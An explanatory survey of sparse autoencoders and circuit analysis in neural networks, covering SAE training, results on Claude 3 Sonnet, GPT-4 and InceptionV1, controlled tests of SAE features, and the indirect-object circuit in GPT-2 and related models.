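A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions, weighted by those strengths:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The language model stays fixed while training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

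L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many or strong features. Each direction dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same vector in many ways. Suppose a layer's two neurons output 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains one direction for each neuron and a third, (0.6, 0.8), for "French". The autoencoder could use the two neuron directions with strengths 3 and 4, or "French" alone with strength 5. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second.

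The penalty also biases feature strengths toward zero, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If only one feature is present, with true strength a, the loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one below 0.1 comes out as 0. Raising λ describes the activation with fewer features but loses more of it, and there is no theory for choosing the best value.

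Two later designs reduce shrinkage by choosing which features to keep without penalising their strength. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it can be trained on reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced for SAEs in 2024, gives each feature a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. If the encoder produces 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.02, a top-2 autoencoder keeps the first two, as does a JumpReLU autoencoder with all its thresholds at 0.1. On another token, the JumpReLU autoencoder might keep five features or none, while the top-2 autoencoder still keeps two.

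Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE) over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because it can handle billions of examples. Another reason was that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

Papers usually call the dictionary's entries features, although an entry may not match anything the language model represents. That has to be checked separately.

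### A one-layer transformer, 2023

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, the part that the 2021 derivations couldn't explain. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for the strongest. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature, which draws noticeably on 27 neurons. The neuron that matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed the feature.

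The researchers picked the Arabic script feature because a computer can easily recognise Arabic letters. To judge typical features, one of them scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, since top examples alone can make a polysemantic neuron look simple. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from a single judge and 162 features and neurons.

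Pinning a feature at a high value during text generation produced output that matched the feature's interpretation. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the rest of the model uses the activations.

One can measure how much the dictionary misses by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and checking how much the model's predictions worsen. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the predictions, meaning that the substitution worsened them 21% as much as deleting the layer did. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%.

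### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

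About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

The best-known feature found in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features also responded to matching images. The model therefore seems to use some of the same directions to represent a thing in text and in images. An autoencoder that had only memorised patterns in its training text would be unlikely to have features that respond to matching images.

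Another feature responds to errors in code. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to more than typos, since it fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs.

Templeton and colleagues tested such features by steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was held at ten times its highest normal value. It produced a false error message for correct code when the error feature was turned up. When that feature was made strongly negative, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These experiments show what the features can cause, but they are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use because the values lie far outside the normal range.

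Ablation gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses its features. The researchers gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Two features contributed most to the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". One represents a wish to be alone and the other represents sadness, which the text never mentions.

For each of four features with simple meanings, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, rated how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the feature's description. Texts that activated a feature strongly fitted well, but those that activated it weakly fitted less well. In a separate comparison, 100 random features were significantly easier to explain than 100 random neurons. For 82% of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not simply duplicate a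 neuron.

These tests mostly measure whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. This matters if someone wants to use a feature to detect deception, for example, because a feature that fires only on deception could still miss most cases of it.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all in every layer with their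 methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

### GPT-4, June 2024

A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a top-k autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. They applied it to the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network and trained it on 40 billion tokens. They kept dead features to only 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead features on what the live ones fail to reconstruct.

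They measured what the reconstruction loses in two ways, and the results look very different. By the measure used for the one-layer model, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. The 98.2% figure makes the reconstruction look better than it is because it compares the damage with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which erases everything the model has computed so far. Almost any reconstruction is better than that. The comparison with training computation gives a much better idea of how far the features are from a full account of the model.

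Gao and colleagues also found that the method OpenAI had used to score explanations of GPT-2's neurons gives too much weight to whether an explanation covers the cases where a feature fires, and too little to whether it excludes the cases where the feature doesn't. For example, one feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "fires on 'stop'" still got a high score. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific, so they used several other measures, including whether any single feature could be used to answer one of 61 yes-or-no questions about properties of a text, such as its language. Most of these measures improved with dictionary size.

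Reconstruction also improved with size, but the researchers' fitted formula suggests a limit. With 128 active features per token, the formula leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained at 16 million features and 18% with an unlimited number. The 18% is an extrapolation, but the fits were substantially better when they included a minimum error above zero. Some of that remaining error could be noise, or it could come from structure that doesn't consist of a few straight directions.

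Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. The researchers note that an infinitely large dictionary could contain a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It could then reconstruct each token's activation without error using a single feature, but the features would explain nothing.

### Open dictionaries

Outsiders can't experiment on the internals of Claude or GPT-4, so open collections of sparse autoencoders make such results much easier to check. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Llama Scope, from the same year, has 256 top-k autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters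 and adds transcoders, which reproduce what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

These dictionaries are much smaller than the ones for Claude and GPT-4, and the two company studies each concentrated on one layer. These cover many layers, so researchers can use them to follow how a representation changes through the model.

### Back to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied SAEs to the network where polysemantic neurons had first hindered interpretability research. She trained them on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of neurons they decomposed. She sampled positions with large activations more often, because most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations.

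The curve detectors were a good test because Olah's group had already studied them closely. Gorton repeated the 2020 experiment with artificial curves. Some SAE features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron responded to strongly. The network had a more complete set of curve detectors than its individual neurons revealed, and the others were spread over combinations of neurons.

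The original researchers had also found a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a flaw in the autoencoder, so she trained two more with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows how much the researcher's choice of penalty can affect which features appear.

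Other neurons also separated into distinct features. One that had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without counting how many features are interpretable. Still, the curve result is persuasive because it uses a test that other researchers had designed for neurons.

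InceptionV1's later layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first decomposed single branches, assuming that each feature would be in the branch whose filter size suited it best. When she trained an SAE on all branches of mixed3b together, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, as the original researchers had found, but many other features seemed to be spread across branches.

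*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the analysis to layers mixed4a through mixed4e, using top-k autoencoders. Many features concentrated in the 5×5 branches respond to animals. In mixed4b they often detect animals facing left or right, while in mixed4d and mixed4e they tend to be species-specific. The paper also traces a small circuit from the left- and right-facing detectors to an animal-face feature, and from there to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. This evidence, too, consists of selected examples. Neither paper tests the most famous case from these layers, the car detector whose output seems to be spread across dog neurons. If superposition is the right explanation, an SAE trained on the layer containing those dog neurons should recover a car feature.

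### Splitting and absorption

The number of features an SAE finds depends on the size of its dictionary, an effect researchers call feature splitting. This makes it hard to treat features as fixed parts of a model. In the one-layer transformer, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary eight times as large had three, one of which fired mainly on digits, and a still larger one had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest.

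Feature splitting can reveal distinctions that the model itself makes. In the one-layer transformer, a general feature for "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of words such as "denominator". In a larger dictionary, a version specific to machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues suggested that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which a small dictionary summarises. If so, there is no need to find the right dictionary size, because each size describes the features at a different level of detail. However, these levels don't nest neatly. Features merge as well as split between sizes, and larger dictionaries contain some entirely new ones, such as a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features that the 1-million-feature dictionary lacked.

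Feature absorption is harder to reconcile with a simple mapping between features and concepts. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied SAE features that seem to mean "this word starts with S" and found that they fail to fire on some words that do. In those cases, a feature for the particular word, such as "short", has absorbed the first-letter information.

The sparsity penalty can cause this directly. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the rest of the word. Using a feature for each gives a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation just as well with a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41. The single feature therefore gives a lower loss, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short". Training a top-k autoencoder also favors the single feature,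 because it takes up one of the k places instead of two. The language model may represent the first letter in the same way for every word, even though the dictionary's "starts with S" feature appears to have arbitrary exceptions.

### Circles and curves

SAEs are also built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, with a strength that measures how much of the feature is present. Days of the week don't fit this assumption well. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days in a circle, and the months in another.

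Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which a single direction can't capture. If Monday is at angle 0 and each day adds 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees, the horizontal coordinate, cos(angle), is about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them. The vertical coordinate separates these two days but confuses other points on the circle. Together, the two coordinates identify every day, and moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. Changing the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the circle plays a part in the computation. Grouping related SAE features revealed such structures, which the individual features don't describe.

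Anthropic's 2025 study of line breaks found a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will end. It tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of the residual stream. Individual SAE features respond to overlapping ranges of the count, so as the line gets longer, one feature fades and the next becomes active. Some attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near.

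A list of active features describes this computation correctly but splits it into many pieces. Someone reading only the list would see separate detectors for short, medium and long lines, and might miss that they all track one number. A larger dictionary would probably divide the curve more finely. Templeton and colleagues had already thought it plausible that models store such higher-dimensional structures in superposition, alongside ordinary directions. If so, researchers need a way to recognise which features belong together, and SAEs don't provide one by themselves.

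## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders

Much of the case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rests on how readable their features are. Finding good explanations for 90% of an SAE's features is impressive if a suitable comparison gives 20%, but means little if the comparison also gives 90%. Since 2025, researchers have run several such comparisons by randomising the language model or parts of the SAE, repeating training with a different random seed, and testing SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks.

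### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so any readable features must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, while others had random ones. In a stricter control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even repeated words had unrelated input vectors.

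A language model wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE, based on examples. It was then given text with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the stricter control scored close to chance.

A random network can produce readable features because it still starts from the same vector every time the word "Paris" appears. Later layers scramble that vector in a consistent way, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word. "Fires on the word Paris" is then an accurate explanation of the feature, even though the network has learned nothing about Paris.

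Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models the features kept firing on only one or a few tokens. So the SAE features did differ between trained and random models, but the usual interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

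The result depends on the model and the data. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

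### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, so training could change when each feature fired but not its direction. In another they fixed the encoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

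The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
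|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

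However, the soft-frozen SAE still had considerable room to learn, so it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature that training favours. A random direction in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 with a given feature. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible cosine with such a feature from about 0.6 to about 0.3. The probing score then fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681, which suggests that the room to learn explains only part of the result.

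The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test. It did much worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing but nearly as well on probing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance, so finding one good feature is weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept. In a later layer, the editing scores were also close, at 0.512 for the trained SAE and at least 0.491 for every frozen version.

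Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But the top-k SAE recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. Its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where top-k SAEs with frozen parts were again competitive with trained ones.

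### Training again with a different seed

If SAEs uncover a language model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations but with different random seeds, and so different initial weights, should find roughly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unshared features were interpretable,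 so a single SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

Earlier studies had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite work in which more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU rather than top-k. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty. Longer training increased the overlap too, but larger dictionaries reduced it. This is a problem because researchers had moved towards larger dictionaries to try to find every feature in a large model.

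The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, and removing one has little effect. As a group, though, they tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional subspaces in every run.

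Two dictionaries can cover the same region without sharing any features. Suppose one SAE covers a four-dimensional region with the directions (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), and another covers it with (½,½,½,½), (½,½,−½,−½), (½,−½,½,−½) and (½,−½,−½,½). Every direction in the first set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second, so no features match by the 0.7 standard.

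Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from several runs into more stable SAEs that explained as much variance. The method helps anyone who needs a reliable dictionary, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

### Detecting concepts

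Researchers can test SAEs on a practical task without knowing which features are the true ones. If SAEs separate concepts well, they should help people detect those concepts, especially when training examples are scarce or unreliable.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features from Gemma-2-9B with several methods that used the model's activations directly, across 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not improve average performance, whether training examples were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. In separate comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from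 the training data.

A feature with a readable description can miss cases that the description covers. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, it scored 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The study also shows that the SAE probes' win rate depended on whether the baselines could use the same tokens. When both used only a text's last token, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use features from every token but the baselines still used only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. Their win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

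Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to perform slightly better in probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. They regard their results as one data point on SAEs' usefulness, and note that even a perfect set of features might give probes only a small advantage.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, some of whose members had helped build the Gemma Scope SAEs, published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent. The team also announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite that report as evidence that other approaches often outperform SAEs.

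### Steering, and the cost of a bad label

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

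One of the simplest competing methods was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. The comparison also included principal component analysis (PCA), which found the direction along which activations varied most in texts with the concept.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
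| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

SAEs detected concepts only slightly better than PCA when Wu and colleagues chose features by their published descriptions. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the problem therefore lay in the descriptions rather than the SAE's directions. But counting words scored 0.914, so the test is weak evidence about whether SAEs capture concepts that go beyond vocabulary.

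Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels also improve steering. They matched SAE features to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site that also passed a check on their likely effect on the output. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the score AxBench had reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still fell short of prompting.

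This shows that some SAE features can steer a model well, but not that every concept a user needs will have a good feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches. They also needed labelled data to find those matches, and an SAE loses one of its main advantages if the user already has labelled examples of the concept.

### Concepts nobody has labelled

SAEs may be more useful for finding unexpected concepts than for detecting known ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods in their comparison require a researcher to specify the concept in advance, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidates to browse.

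Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the strongest feature responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then discovered that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature kept firing on ungrammatical sentences that were labeled "grammatical". The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression could also have revealed both problems, although they had first noticed them through the SAE.

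The grammar example does suggest one advantage of SAEs. On sentences that three language models together judged to be mislabelled, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. The SAE had learned the feature without labels, although the researchers used them to select it. Researchers could test discovery properly by hiding an unusual property in a model and measuring whether people find it more often, or sooner, with an SAE than with other tools.

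### Readable features without superposition

The success of SAEs does not confirm superposition, the hypothesis that motivated their design. An SAE could also recover readable features from a layer whose features are all orthogonal.

Finding that readable features outnumber dimensions wouldn't settle the matter either, because many of those features could represent positions along a single curve, as the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do.

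The experiments with random networks don't refute superposition. If an activation x is a sum of overlapping feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same features are present in new directions. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve superposition already present in the input, or even add to it. An SAE trained on a random network might then correctly find superposition that the network never learned. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

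A decisive test would need a list of features that didn't come from an SAE. The list would need more features than the layer has dimensions, and the features would have to vary independently, so that they couldn't all be positions on a few curves. Researchers would then have to change each feature and show that later layers respond as expected.

Controlled tests would also have to measure interference. If two features overlap, activating one strongly should make the model act as if the other were weakly present, unless a later step filters this out. Features at right angles wouldn't interfere this way.

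Older decomposition methods could be usefully compared with SAEs. Standard independent component analysis looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, and finds at most as many as there are dimensions. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation describes activations as sums of directions with strengths that can't be negative, and can work under the same limit. If either method explained the model's behaviour as well as a much larger SAE dictionary, with as few features active at a time, there would be little reason to assume that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

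## The same circuits and features sought in different models

Universality is weak when separately trained models use similar algorithms, and strong when their internal representations are also similar. Comparing circuits mainly tests the weak form, while comparing neurons, dictionary features or whole activation spaces mainly tests the strong form.

### A circuit for choosing a name

One of the most studied language-model circuits completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a book to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which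 makes it about e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as probable.

Ordinary patching lets a change in one head's output spread through all later components, so it can't show whether the head affects the prediction itself or only affects another head that does. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which works as follows for a head's direct effect on the output:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record what every head outputs.
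2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct, and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original sentence once more, but give one head its output from the second run and hold all the other heads at their values from the first.
4. Measure how far the logit difference between the two names falls.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that affected those heads' queries, keys or values, and kept working backwards. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

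| Group | Where the heads attend in the example | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
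| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit finds the repeated name, rules it out and copies the one that remains. Its induction heads attend to the positions expected from the 2021 derivation, but here they mainly give later heads the position of the first "John" rather than predict that "went" follows "John". When the researchers changed only this position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using a different repeated name in the same position had little effect.

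### How good is the explanation?

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The test covered only the attention heads, because the researchers left the MLP layers in place. Without the MLP layers after the first, the model couldn't do the task at all.

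Faithfulness alone doesn't identify the right circuit. A simpler version of the circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half of the mechanism.

The researchers therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing how both performed. The two performed similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked. A third test, minimality, checked for unnecessary heads. Each head had an effect of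 at least 1% of the logit difference once certain others were removed, though some contributed very little.

If the circuit works by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make the model choose the wrong name more often. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John the share was 0.4%. The prediction held, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis hadn't covered.

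### Looking for the circuit elsewhere

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the same kinds of head in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, but one behaved differently. GPT-2 small's negative name movers work against the right answer, perhaps to avoid overconfidence. In GPT-2 medium, the negative head attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit, which made it the most important single head for the task.

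They then gave GPT-2 medium a task about coloured objects. The prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The repeated word, "pencil", points towards the answer, whereas in the other task the model has to rule out the repeated name. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) served both. The main difference was that the colour task used three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question, instead of the three inhibition heads and the negative head.

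The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, because its mover heads often picked the wrong colour from the list. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Choosing those colours required knowing the right answer, so the gain doesn't mean the model became better at the task. Changing the inhibition heads also turned the mover heads away from the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts. This is more useful evidence, because it shows that the connection between the two groups works even on sentences of a quite different kind.

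The 78% overlap is harder to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits of whole heads and MLP layers overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the ARC question-answering benchmark, while circuits of individual neurons are specific to their task. Two tasks can therefore share heads without sharing an algorithm, perhaps because one head can have several functions. Merullo and colleagues' intervention is better evidence of a shared algorithm than their count of shared heads.

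Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in every model that learned the name task. The heads performing a given function then changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, another lost its ability to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as a head in a later layer gained it.

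The algorithm was much more stable than the heads that carried it out. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of removing one step of the name circuit by the effect of removing everything that could have played the same role. This ratio was above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% for the other steps, and it did not change sharply as individual heads joined or left the circuit. Larger models used more components, but most were of the same types. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. The negative heads in Pythia, like those in GPT-2 medium, helped by suppressing the wrong name.

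This is good but limited evidence for weak universality, because all the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and the researchers chose tasks that small models could learn. Harder tasks may allow more than one solution, and models learn different algorithms even for some simple arithmetic.

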